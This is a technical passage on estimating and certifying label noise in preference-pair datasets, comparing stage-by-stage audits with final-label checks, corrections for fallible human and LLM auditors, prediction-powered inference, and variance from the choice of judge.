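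Agreement with a reward model is a much better predictor of whether people will reject a label. People rejected few of the original labels that Skywork's filter kept and nearly all of those it discarded. Grouping the original 40 million pairs this way would have cut the checks needed to estimate their overall noise rate by more than half. Targeting which pairs to check would have added almost nothing, because the outcome was fairly predictable in both groups. But once a filter has removed the pairs whose labels disagree with the reward model's preferences, the auditor needs a different model to separate the rest.

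ATLAS's gains also depend on the noise rate. They were largest on data with 17–18% errors. On CleanCoNLL, which has 1.2% errors, choosing what to check saved only 12 checks out of 293. A margin of two percentage points is also too coarse for many preference audits. At a measured error rate of 4%, the interval would reach 6%, so the dataset would fail a 5% tolerance.

ATLAS also has practical limitations. It updates its choice after every check, while reviewers usually work in batches. It treats all checks as requiring equal effort, although comparing two long answers takes more time than identifying an animal. Lin and colleagues leave differences in effort and expert error to future work. Expert error is the more serious problem for preference pairs, because even careful reviewers often disagree about which response is better.

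## Checking every stage or only the final labels

The audits described so far sample finished pairs. An auditor can also check each stage separately, by comparing pairs before and after it, and use the results to calculate the finished dataset's noise rate. Engineers face the same choice with systems that are expensive to test whole, such as weapons, and have worked out what tests of the parts can show about the whole. For preference data, checking final labels is usually the cheaper way to find the noise rate. Stage checks are more useful for finding a fault or predicting the effect of replacing a component.

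### Four stages and no errors found

Suppose a pipeline has no filter and four stages that almost never reverse a pair. The developer wants to establish with 95% confidence that the noise rate is below 5%. The developer can do this in three ways, and in each the data passes only if no check finds an error.

| Audit | Checks per stage | Total checks | Chance of passing if each stage errs on 0.1% of pairs |
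|---|---|---|---|
| Final labels only | none | 59 | 79% |
| Every stage, one joint bound | 59 | 236 | 79% |
| Every stage, tolerance and risk split equally | 349 | 1,396 | 25% |

The first row is the ordinary 59-check plan. The joint bound in the second row comes from the theory of series systems, which work only if all their components work. A pair that no stage has reversed corresponds to a working system. If the stages err independently, the share of such pairs is S = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − ε₃)(1 − ε₄). The noise rate is at most 1 − S, the share of pairs with at least one reversal.

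If the auditor makes nᵢ checks of stage i, the probability that all of them are clean is

(1 − ε₁)^n₁ × (1 − ε₂)^n₂ × (1 − ε₃)^n₃ × (1 − ε₄)^n₄ ≤ S^m,

where m is the smallest of the four sample sizes. The inequality holds because each factor is at most 1, so replacing its exponent with the smaller m cannot reduce it. The auditor can rule out any S for which S^m is below the consumer's risk δ, which leaves

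e ≤ 1 − δ^(1/m).

For m = 59 and δ = 5%, the limit is 4.95%. The limit has to allow for the case where all the errors come from the least-sampled stage, because the two sides of the inequality are then equal. It is therefore still 4.95% if an auditor makes 59 clean checks of the rewriter and 1,000 of every other stage.

With one more check per stage, the auditor no longer has to assume that stages err on unrelated pairs. The noise rate is at most the sum of the stage error rates, however the errors overlap. If the auditor draws a separate random sample for each stage, the probability of n clean checks at every stage is at most exp(−n(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄)), because 1 − ε is at most exp(−ε). At n = 60 and a sum of 5%, this bound is exp(−3), or 4.98%, so 60 clean checks per stage are enough to show with 95% confidence that the noise rate is below 5%.

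The third audit requires each stage to have an error rate below 1.25%, with a risk of 1.25%. The zero-failure formula gives ln 0.0125 / ln 0.9875 = 348.4, or 349 checks per stage. This is the right plan if every stage needs its own limit, but it is wasteful if only the whole pipeline needs one. If all the checks are clean, they support a joint limit of 0.85%, far below the 5% tolerance.

*Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) gives a smaller example of the same waste. One component passes all six of its tests, and the other passes all eight. At 90% confidence, the joint calculation shows that the system works at least 68.1% of the time. Splitting the 10% risk of error between the components and multiplying their separate limits gives only 41.7%.

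A component that appears more than once needs more checks. *Calculation of Lower Confidence Bounds on System Reliability* (Michalowicz, 1984) describes methods that a US Army-led working group recommended for weapons. If a component without test failures appears twice in a series, its tests count for half as much. If a pipeline runs the same rewriter twice, with the same error rate each time, 59 checks of the rewriter that find no errors limit the combined error rate of the two passes to 9.7%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 117 such checks.

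### When some checks find errors

The joint calculation is harder once the auditor has found errors, because the same total can be divided among the stages in different ways. Harris and Soms (1980), in *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems*, credit Robert Buehler with the first significant work on this problem, in 1957. His method ranks all possible sets of test results from worst to best. It then finds every combination of component reliabilities for which the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one is above δ. The confidence limit is the lowest system reliability among these combinations.

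Finding that minimum is difficult with more than two components, and a search that stops too early gives a limit that is too high. In Li's example with six and eight clean tests, a search might stop at component reliabilities of 0.85 each and give 72.3% instead of 68.1%. Li's program avoids this by keeping a guaranteed lower bound while it searches. Its numerical tests cover at most two components, and the computation grows quickly with each added component.

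Engineers have long used a simpler approximation, the Lindstrom–Madden method. Michalowicz gives the steps:

1. Multiply the components' observed success rates to estimate the reliability of the system.
2. Take the smallest number of tests on any component as the number of tests of the system.
3. Multiply that number by the estimated failure rate to get an equivalent number of failures.
4. Calculate the ordinary binomial limit from these two numbers.

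In his example, three components are tested 25, 50 and 63 times, and the estimated reliability is 96%. The method treats this as one failure in 25 tests of the whole system, which gives a lower limit of 85.3% at 90% confidence.

Harris and Soms proved that, for several common ways of ranking the results, the method never overstates Buehler's limit. It can also come close to that limit. With 10, 12 and 30 tests, and three failures in the component tested 12 times, the method gives 50.0% and the exact limit is at most 52.5%. The 52.5% comes from the component with 12 tests, so the smallest sample does not determine the limit alone once failures occur. Schuberg's free software *serieslcb* (2019) compares several such limits by simulation.

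### Stages with real error rates

Pipelines for preference data often have stages that err on several per cent of pairs. An auditor of such stages will usually want to estimate the noise rate and its margin of error. The standard reference is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Its main part (JCGM, 2008) gives the variance of a result calculated from several measured quantities as a sum with one term per quantity. Each term is the quantity's variance multiplied by the square of its sensitivity, which is how much the result changes per unit change in that quantity.

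For stages that err independently, the rule gives

Var(e) ≈ Σ (∂e/∂εᵢ)² εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)/nᵢ.

The product formula for the noise rate gives the sensitivity ∂e/∂εᵢ as the product of 1 − 2ε over all the other stages. It is below 1 because the other stages cancel some of the extra errors. The table applies the rule to the three stages of the constructed pipeline that can reverse a pair, with 500 checks of each.

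| Stage | Error rate | Sensitivity | Standard error of the rate | Share of the final variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 10% | 0.88 | 1.3 points | 67% |
| Rewriting | 5% | 0.78 | 1.0 points | 28% |
| Formatting | 1% | 0.72 | 0.4 points | 5% |

The stage audit's 1,500 checks give a combined noise rate of 14.7%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Checking 500 final labels gives a standard error of 1.6 points, so the stage audit is slightly more precise but takes three times as many checks. Checking 1,500 final labels would give a standard error of 0.9 points, and about 600 would be enough to match the stage audit's precision.

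Like the textbook interval, the rule fails when a sample contains no errors. If the formatting code reversed 0.1% of pairs, 61% of samples of 500 would contain no reversed pairs. Buehler's method and the Lindstrom–Madden approximation don't have this problem.

It also assumes that the errors in the stage estimates are unrelated. JCGM gives the example of ten resistors connected in series, all calibrated against one standard resistor with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. If the standard is off, all ten values are off in the same direction, so the total uncertainty is 1 ohm. Treating the calibrations as independent would wrongly give 0.32 ohms. One reviewer who checks every stage can have the same effect as the shared standard. If that reviewer's strictness adds an uncertainty of one point to each of the three stage rates, it adds an uncertainty of 2.4 points to the final rate, compared with 1.4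 points if three reviewers with unrelated habits each checked one stage.

### Dividing the checks between stages

Checking some stages takes more work than checking others. A reviewer can check construction by comparing the two responses once, at about $1.30, but checking the rewriter takes one comparison before the rewrite and one after, or $2.60. Formatting needs only a glance to see whether the responses changed places, perhaps $0.13. If cᵢ is the cost of one check of stage i, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from choosing

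nᵢ proportional to (∂e/∂εᵢ) × √(εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)/cᵢ).

This is Neyman allocation with sensitivity and cost added. Berry (1972), in *Optimal Sampling Schemes for Estimating System Reliability by Testing Components*, derived the same dependence on cost for components the tester knows little about beforehand. If testing one component costs four times as much as testing the other, the best plan is to test it about half as often. In one of his examples, this means 35 tests of the more expensive component and 72 of the other.

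| Plan for $2,015 | Construction | Rewriting | Formatting | Standard error of the noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1.4 points |
| Best division | 775 | 354 | 664 | 1.3 points |
| Final labels only | 1,550 final labels in total | | | 0.9 points |

Dividing checks optimally among the stages is only slightly better than dividing them equally, and the auditor needs rough error rates for each stage to calculate the optimal division. Checking the final labels instead of the stages helps far more.

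Costs matter much less when the goal is to certify that the system meets a limit. Mazumdar (1977), in *An Optimum Procedure for Component Testing*, looked for the cheapest test that would reject bad series systems and accept good ones with stated probabilities, when components fail at a constant rate. The best plan tests every component for the same length of time, whatever the tests cost. The joint bound for preference data leads to a similar rule. An auditor who makes 200 checks of the cheap formatting stage and only 30 of the expensive rewriting stage can't rule out a noise rate as high as 9.5%, because all the errors might come from rewriting.

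A stage that a script can check on every pair is an exception. Michalowicz treats components with a known reliability as if they had been tested an unlimited number of times, so their sample is never the smallest. If a script compares all 60,000 pairs before and after formatting, the formatting error rate has no sampling error, and the auditor can use the whole budget for the other stages.

### The cost of measuring a filter

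The constructed pipeline ends with a judge that keeps 90% of right pairs and 30% of wrong ones. An auditor needs both shares to calculate the noise rate after filtering. The first is easy to measure because most pairs are right, but the second is much harder because the auditor has to find enough wrong pairs first.

To measure a share of 30% within five percentage points at 95% confidence, the auditor needs

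1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.05² = 323 wrong pairs.

Only 14.7% of the pairs that reach the judge are wrong, so an auditor has to check about 2,200 pairs before filtering to find about 320 wrong ones. Estimating the share of correct pairs that the filter keeps takes only about 160 checks. Measuring the filter takes more checks when the incoming data is cleaner. If 5% of incoming pairs were wrong, the auditor would need about 6,500.

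Medical researchers use the same calculation, known as Buderer's formula, to plan studies of diagnostic tests. They divide the number of sick people needed by the share of people who have the disease to get the number to enrol, as *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* explains. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a Liberian study of screening for diabetic eye disease, needed 139 people with the eye disease to measure a detection rate of 90% within five percentage points. The researchers assumed that 10% of people with diabetes had the eye disease, so they would have had to enrol about 1,390.

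The filter's records show exactly how many pairs the judge kept and how many it discarded, so the auditor can sample the two groups separately, in proportion to their size. This reduces the checks needed for the same precision from 2,200 to about 1,750.

An auditor who only wants the final noise rate doesn't need to measure the filter. Of 2,200 pairs checked before filtering, the judge keeps about 1,790, and these are enough to estimate the final noise rate to within about one percentage point. The other 410 help measure the filter but don't improve that estimate. With a 10% tolerance, checking 215 finished pairs is usually enough to certify the dataset, and takes about a tenth of the work of measuring the filter.

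Another shortcut is to deliberately reverse 323 correctly labeled pairs and count how many the judge keeps. This saves most of the checking, but the pipeline's own mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), a study of how language-model pipelines lose accuracy between stages, cites an experiment in which researchers planted errors in the messages of cooperating AI agents. An added inspector recovered up to 96.4% of them. A developer who expected the same success with natural errors could greatly underestimate how many errors remain.

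### What stage checks add

A final-label audit can show that a dataset fails without showing which component to fix. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) studied pipelines that retrieve documents and then have a language model write an answer from them. In the test runs, 71% of the wrong answers originated before the answer-writing stage, so an engineer who started by improving the writing model would usually have worked on the wrong component.

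In the same study, 202 of 551 faulty runs (37%) still produced a correct answer. In a preference pipeline, a second reversal can hide a fault in the same way, although this is rare in the constructed example. The hidden fault can show up later if a developer repairs only the formatting code, because the pairs that this code used to correct will then be mislabeled.

Checking each stage also helps separate faults that need different repairs. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) ran a multi-stage language-model pipeline on deliberately degraded evidence. Only 17 of 240 linked sequences of runs preserved a successful result. In 143 of the others, a parser failure spread through later stages, and in 71 the pipeline detected the poor evidence but did not recover. A better parser might help with the 143 but would do little for the 71.

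A developer who knows each stage's error rate can also estimate how much a repair would lower the noise rate. In the constructed pipeline before filtering, halving the construction errors would lower the noise rate from 14.7% to 10.3%. Removing every rewriting error would lower it to 10.8%, and removing every formatting error only to 14.0%.

A developer who checks every stage can replace one component, check only the new one, and reuse the results for the others. If a new rewriter reverses 2% of pairs instead of 5%, the product formula gives a new noise rate of 12.4%. A developer who audits only the final labels would have to draw and check a new sample.

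Error rates from an earlier audit can be safely reused for unchanged stages only if those stages still receive similar pairs. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), GPT-4o acted as the planner for other models and introduced an error in 11% of cases on code generation, 29% on logic questions and 40% on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions. A new prompt source could change an unchanged stage's error rate by as much. A new rewriter can also change the error rate of the judge that receives its output.

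### Errors that stages share

Auditing each stage separately does not show whether the stages err on the same pairs. Even if the auditor knew all three stage error rates exactly, the constructed pipeline's noise rate before filtering could be anywhere from 4% to 16%, so more stage checks would not narrow this range. The standard error of 1.4 points applies only if the stages err independently. A random sample of final labels doesn't need this assumption, because each label already includes the combined effect of all the stages.

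Engineers recognise the same limitation. Li allows for extra parameters that describe dependence, because component reliabilities alone may not determine how often a system works. A newer part of JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) warns that ignoring dependencies between inputs without justification can lead to wrong decisions about whether something meets a specification.

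Language models can make the same errors as one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

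A stage can also do worse because it receives the output of an earlier one. *The Decomposition Tax* cites a study of software tests written by language models. The tests detected 25% of faults when the model wrote them separately from the code, but only 14% when it wrote them after the code. Checking a stage on specially prepared inputs could therefore underestimate its error rate in the real pipeline.

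### Tracing the same pairs through all stages

Tracing is a compromise between auditing every stage and auditing only the final labels. The auditor draws a random sample of pairs at the start, saves every version of each pair, and has reviewers judge the order after each stage. The same sample then gives the error rate of each stage, the overlap between the stages' errors, and the final noise rate.

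The GUM supports this design when a result is not a simple weighted sum of its inputs. It notes that calculating the result for each complete set of observations and then averaging the results may be better than averaging each input first. For traced pairs, this means counting those whose final order is wrong. The count is valid whether or not the stages err independently. Tracing 59 pairs and finding no reversal at any stage is enough to show that fewer than 5% of pairs were ever reversed.

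Tracing also requires fewer comparisons, because the same judgement serves as the one after construction and the one before rewriting. If a script checks the formatting, 500 traced pairs need 1,000 comparisons, which cost $1,300, while separate samples would need 1,500. The standard error of the noise rate before filtering is 1.6 points, the same as for 500 final labels.

A sample of 500 pairs is still too small to show reliably whether construction and rewriting tend to err on the same pairs. If they err independently, both will reverse the same pair in an expected two or three cases out of 500. If all their errors fall in the harder half of the data, the expected number is five. With 2,000 traced pairs, the expected numbers are 10 and 20, and independent errors would produce 20 or more less than 1% of the time. The filter is also hard to measure with 500 pairs, because only about 74 would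 reach the judge in the wrong order, and the estimated share of those that the filter keeps would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

A cheaper version works backward from the wrong labels. The auditor checks 500 pairs just before the filter, finds about 74 in the wrong order, and has a reviewer judge only those 74 as they were after construction. A script identifies which of them the formatting code swapped. On average, about 47 of the errors would come from construction, 22 from rewriting and four from formatting. The audit takes 574 comparisons, costs about $750, and gives both the noise rate before filtering and the main source of error. It misses about three pairs in 500 that two stages reversed, and it gives no information about the filter unless the auditor also records which pairs the judge kept.

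Both versions require the pipeline to save each pair under a fixed identifier at every stage. Developers need to set this up before generating the data, because rerunning a language model may produce different text.

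## When the auditor also makes mistakes

Real auditors misjudge some pairs, although the audit plans so far assume they don't. Unaided people matched Skywork's reference labels on only about four pairs in five, and an LLM judge used as an auditor may repeat the pipeline's mistakes. These errors change the measured noise rate. Correcting for them takes extra checks, sometimes so many that a developer would do better without the LLM judge.

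### What a fallible auditor reports

Two rates describe an auditor's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of wrong labels that the auditor flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of right labels that the auditor flags by mistake. If the noise rate is e, correct flags make up a share e·TPR of all pairs and false flags a share (1 − e)·FPR. The reported error rate q is their sum:

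q = e·TPR + (1 − e)·FPR.

Suppose an auditor catches 80% of wrong labels and wrongly flags 10% of right ones. The constructed pipeline's finished dataset has 5.4% noise, so the auditor flags a share q = 0.054 × 0.80 + 0.946 × 0.10 = 13.8% of the pairs. More than two thirds of the flagged pairs have correct labels. The same auditor would flag 10% of the pairs in a dataset with no wrong labels.

False flags do more damage than missed errors because most labels in a usable dataset are correct. The 215-check plan for a 10% tolerance allows up to 14 wrong labels, so data with 5.4% noise normally has an 80% chance of passing. This auditor would flag about 30 of the 215 pairs, and the data would almost certainly fail.

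Factory inspectors make the same two kinds of mistake, and engineers reached the same equation. *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans* (Khan and Duffuaa, 2002) uses q for the apparent fraction of defective items and takes its examples from a 1973 study of inspection error. In its calculations, false alarms increase the inspection work because more lots fail and inspectors then examine every item in them, while missed defects let more bad items through.

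Zero-failure plans are especially sensitive to false alarms. Chattinnawat (2013) found in *Investigating design of zero acceptance number single sampling plans with inspection errors* that error rates of 1% in each direction greatly reduce the chance of passing. By the formula for q, data with 1% noise passes the 59-check plan 55% of the time with a perfect auditor and 31% of the time with an auditor who makes 1% errors of both kinds. Missed errors, in contrast, make bad data more likely to pass. If an auditor never flags a right label but catches only 80% of wrong ones, data with 5% noise passes 59 checks 9% of the time, and it takes 74 checks to bring the consumer's risk back to 5%.

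### Correcting the count

An auditor who knows both error rates can solve the equation for e:

e = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, (0.1378 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 5.4%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides any sampling error in q by 0.70. After n checks, the variance of the corrected estimate is q(1 − q) / (n(TPR − FPR)²), compared with e(1 − e)/n for a perfect auditor. Here the fallible auditor's variance is 4.7 times as large, so it needs 4.7 times as many checks for the same precision.

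Rechecking flagged pairs removes much of the need for extra comparisons. Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates rechecks them, and a flag counts only if both reviewers agree. If their mistakes are independent, the combined TPR falls to 64%, but the FPR falls to 1%. The audit then needs about 2.4 times as many comparisons as it would with a perfect auditor.

These figures treat TPR and FPR as known. In practice, the auditor estimates them from a calibration set, which consists of pairs that have both the auditor's verdict and a trusted reference label. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the full variance. In the notation used here it is

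Var(e) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + e²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − e)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wrong and right labels in the calibration set. Checking more pairs shrinks only the first term.

The other terms can account for most of the variance. In a survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of that variance arises because the test's false positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

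Small calibration sets can also lead to impossible estimates. If the auditor in the example happened to flag 9% of a sample, the corrected noise rate would be −1.4%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates on a film dataset fell below zero because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 calibration examples for each of two conditions, and the corrected difference between them could have been anything from −15 to +20 percentage points.

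Reusing a judge's measured error rates on a new dataset is risky because small changes in those rates can distort the noise estimate. For example, the true noise rate might be 5.4% and the measured FPR 10%. If the judge's FPR on the new dataset is actually 8%, the corrected estimate is 2.7%. If it is 12%, the estimate is 8.1%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) can vary with the model being judged. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, TPR − FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. This difference is the same whether the judge is looking for right or wrong answers. In the biology tests, using the same error rates to correct both models' scores could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. A new response generator could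 similarly change the judge's rates on preference data, so the calibration pairs should come from the dataset being audited.

### A pass-or-fail test for a noisy judge

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build these uncertainties into an acceptance test. They combine a small set of human labels with a large set of judge verdicts. Applied to preference pairs, the test has four steps:

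1. Estimate the judge's TPR and FPR from the human-labeled pairs.
2. Convert the tolerance p into the rate that the judge would report for data exactly at the tolerance: p′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)p.
3. Subtract a safety margin. For a consumer's risk of 5%, the threshold is c = p′ − 1.645 √(p′(1 − p′)/n + p²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − p)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀), where n is the number of pairs the judge checks.
4. Pass the data if the judge flags a smaller share than c.

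Suppose the 80%/10% auditor is an LLM judge that checks all 60,000 pairs. People also label a random 500 of them and find 27 wrong. For a tolerance of 10%, p′ is 17%, the margin is 2.4 points and the threshold is 14.6%. The judge flags 13.8%, so the data passes.

But the threshold varies from one human sample to the next, and data with 5.4% noise would pass only about 70% of the time. An auditor who ignored the judge and counted the wrong labels among the 500 human-checked pairs would pass the same data about 98% of the time.

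Feng and colleagues derived the condition under which the judge helps:

(TPR − FPR)² > [p²·TPR(1 − TPR)/e + (1 − p)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − e)] / (e(1 − e)).

Here the left side is 0.49 and the right side is 2.09, so the judge is far from good enough. In the paper's experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and a safety dataset, the test beat direct checking when the judge was strong, and it kept the rate of wrongful passes near the intended 5%.

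The guarantee is slightly weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The theorem limits the consumer's risk to the chosen level plus an error term that shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes. With only 27 wrong labels in the calibration set, that term may be large enough to matter. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is less reliable for very small calibration sets and rare failures, and suggest Clopper–Pearson limits for those cases.

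They also measured what they call the oracle gap, the loss of power from having to estimate the judge's error rates. It is large in the example. If the developer knew TPR and FPR exactly, the same judge would have about a 90% chance of certifying that the noise is below 6%, a claim that takes about 9,300 perfect human checks to certify. But estimating an FPR of 10% with a standard error of 0.1 points would take 90,000 correctly labeled pairs, more than the dataset contains.

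### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a judge without estimating its TPR and FPR. The auditor takes the share of all pairs that the judge flags and subtracts the judge's average error on the human-checked pairs. If the judge flags 70 pairs in a human-checked sample of 500, and people find 27 wrong labels in that sample, its average error is (70 − 27) / 500 = 8.6%. If it flags 13.8% of the whole dataset, the estimated share of wrong labels is 13.8% − 8.6% = 5.2%.

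Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. It can still be less precise than ignoring the judge. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = human error rate + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabeled pairs − judge's rate on the human-checked sample).

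With λ = 0, the auditor ignores the judge, and with λ = 1, the method is ordinary PPI. The best value in the example is about 0.30. Chen and colleagues showed that when the labels are yes-or-no and the human labels come from a simple random sample, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be in large samples.

An auditor can do better still by choosing which pairs people check. The judge's verdicts divide the dataset into flagged pairs, of which 31% are wrong, and unflagged pairs, of which 1.3% are wrong. Neyman allocation would assign 40% of the human checks to flagged pairs, although they make up only 14% of the dataset. The table compares the methods when the judge has checked all 60,000 pairs.

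| Method | Standard error with 500 human labels | Human labels needed to match 500 direct checks |
|---|---|---|
| Count wrong labels and ignore the judge | 1.0 points | 500 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.0 points | about 1,870 |
| PPI | 1.4 points | about 960 |
| PPI++ | 0.9 points | about 390 |
| Sort by the judge's verdict, then sample each group | 0.7 points | about 250 |

Sorting works best because people still measure the noise, and the judge only guides which pairs they check. As with ATLAS's predictions, a bad judge makes the audit less efficient but doesn't bias it. The auditor has to guess the best split, so the real saving would be somewhat smaller. At $1.30 per human comparison, 250 fewer checks save $325, so judging 60,000 pairs for this purpose alone is worthwhile only if each verdict costs less than about half a cent.

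### When a judge saves human labels

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared direct human checking with the Rogan–Gladen approach in October 2026. Their efficiency ratio divides the number of human labels needed for direct checking by the number needed to calibrate a judge to the same precision. In terms of noise rates, it is

η = e(1 − e)(TPR − FPR)² / [e√(TPR(1 − TPR)) + (1 − e)√(FPR(1 − FPR))]².

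A judge saves human labels only if η is above 1. For the judge in the example, η is 0.27, so calibrating it takes almost four times as many human labels as checking the data directly, even if judge verdicts are free and the developer picks the ideal mix of right and wrong labels for calibration. To break even at 5.4% noise, a judge that catches 80% of wrong labels must wrongly flag fewer than about 2.7% of right ones. If roughly 41% of the labels were wrong, as in Skywork's original data, the 80%/10% judge would just about break even.

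Real judges rarely did better. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Only six of the 56 combinations of judge and answering model had a ratio above 1. The highest ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging a small Llama model. On MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images, no combination saved labels.

A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, but its efficiency ratio was 0.25. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 81% of the time without detecting any errors.

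Judge verdicts also cost money, so even a useful judge may not save any. For the six useful combinations, Choi and colleagues calculated how expensive a human label must be before the judge is cheaper. The break-even prices ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. At $1.30 per human label, four of the six would save money.

These costs leave out the work of finding enough wrong labels to calibrate the judge, so the real savings would be smaller. The comparison also leaves out PPI++ and sorting by the judge's verdict, which can save labels even when the judge fails this test. For a single dataset with a few per cent noise, a developer should therefore have the judge sort the pairs and have people measure the noise.

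### Error from the choice of judge

Some developers skip human labels and report a judge's error rate with an ordinary margin of error. For a judge that flags 13.8% of 60,000 pairs, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.14 points. That figure covers only the uncertainty from sampling the pairs. A different judge might flag a very different share. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), any two LLM annotators disagreed on 10–20% of the labels in BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

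Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls the combined uncertainty total evaluation error and divides it into parts. With N items and M judges, the main terms are

variance ≈ σ²(items)/N + σ²(judges)/M + σ²(items × judges)/(N·M).

The last term covers cases where judges differ on particular items. The middle term does not contain N, so checking more items cannot reduce it.

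Messing applied this to 141 model responses from a safety benchmark, rated by three judges with several versions of the prompt. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges on particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between items contributed 20.8%, and the wording of the prompt on its own contributed less than 0.5%. These shares depend on which judges are in the panel, but when Messing dropped any one of the three, the judge-related terms together still made up 68–83% of the variance.

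In this test and one on political content, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the full ones, so the real uncertainty was two to three times what the usual formula gives. More data makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around one judge's opinion. Messing simulated this with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The target was the average verdict across three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the target only 78% of the time.

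Averaging over three judges and three prompts cut the standard error in the safety test by 49%, at nine times the cost. But the method measures disagreement between judges, so it cannot detect a bias that all of them share, and frontier models share many errors. On Chatbot Arena, averaging raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored each response separately. Agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they chose between two responses, as an auditor of preference pairs would. Human labels from the same dataset address judge bias more directly, because the auditor can use them to measure the bias of the judge in use.

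### A human check of LLM-made labels

In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) examined how many of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, had inconsistent materials, such as a description that did not match the vulnerability. They had a language model label every task twice. The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the other 107.

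A model run twice with the same prompt can make the same mistake both times, so Ding and Wu checked a sample of the 1,400 agreed labels. Two reviewers independently examined each sampled task without seeing the original label.

| Original label | Tasks | Checked | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
| Fixed version still contains a matching defect | 149 | 25 | 2 |
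| Other inconsistencies | 117 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 1,400 | 90 | 2 |

The simple error rate is 2 / 90 = 2.2%, but the reviewers deliberately checked a larger share of the tasks labeled inconsistent. Weighting each group by its size corrects for this and gives (149 / 1,400) × (2 / 25) = 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400. Both mistakes were false alarms, and each exposed a gap in the labeling rules. In one, the model overlooked a later repair that was already in the fixed version. In the other, it applied a description to a function that the description did not cover.

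Ding and Wu do not treat 0.85% as an upper limit. The 40 checks in the largest group found no errors, but that rules out only error rates above about 7.5%, or 85 tasks. If the model had missed that many problems, the share of inconsistent tasks in the benchmark would be 28% instead of the reported 22.4%. More than half of the review's checks were in the two smaller groups, where they could find false alarms, so the evidence about missed problems is weak.

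### Unreliable human reviewers

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and even low error rates can change the result of an audit. A careful reviewer who catches 95% of wrong labels and wrongly flags 2% of right ones would report 5.7% noise in a dataset that has 4%, which would put the dataset over a 5% tolerance.

Many reviewers rate the same content inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines cases where one person rated the same or similar content more than once. One person rated an identical reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems that differed only in wording. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

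Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of raters also rated content about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and adding more raters of the same kind would not remove that difference. The study doesn't establish that the consistent raters' verdicts are more correct or that filtering raters produces better reward models. It also found that traits such as demographics and ideology hardly predict who will be inconsistent, so an auditor can't screen for inconsistency in advance.

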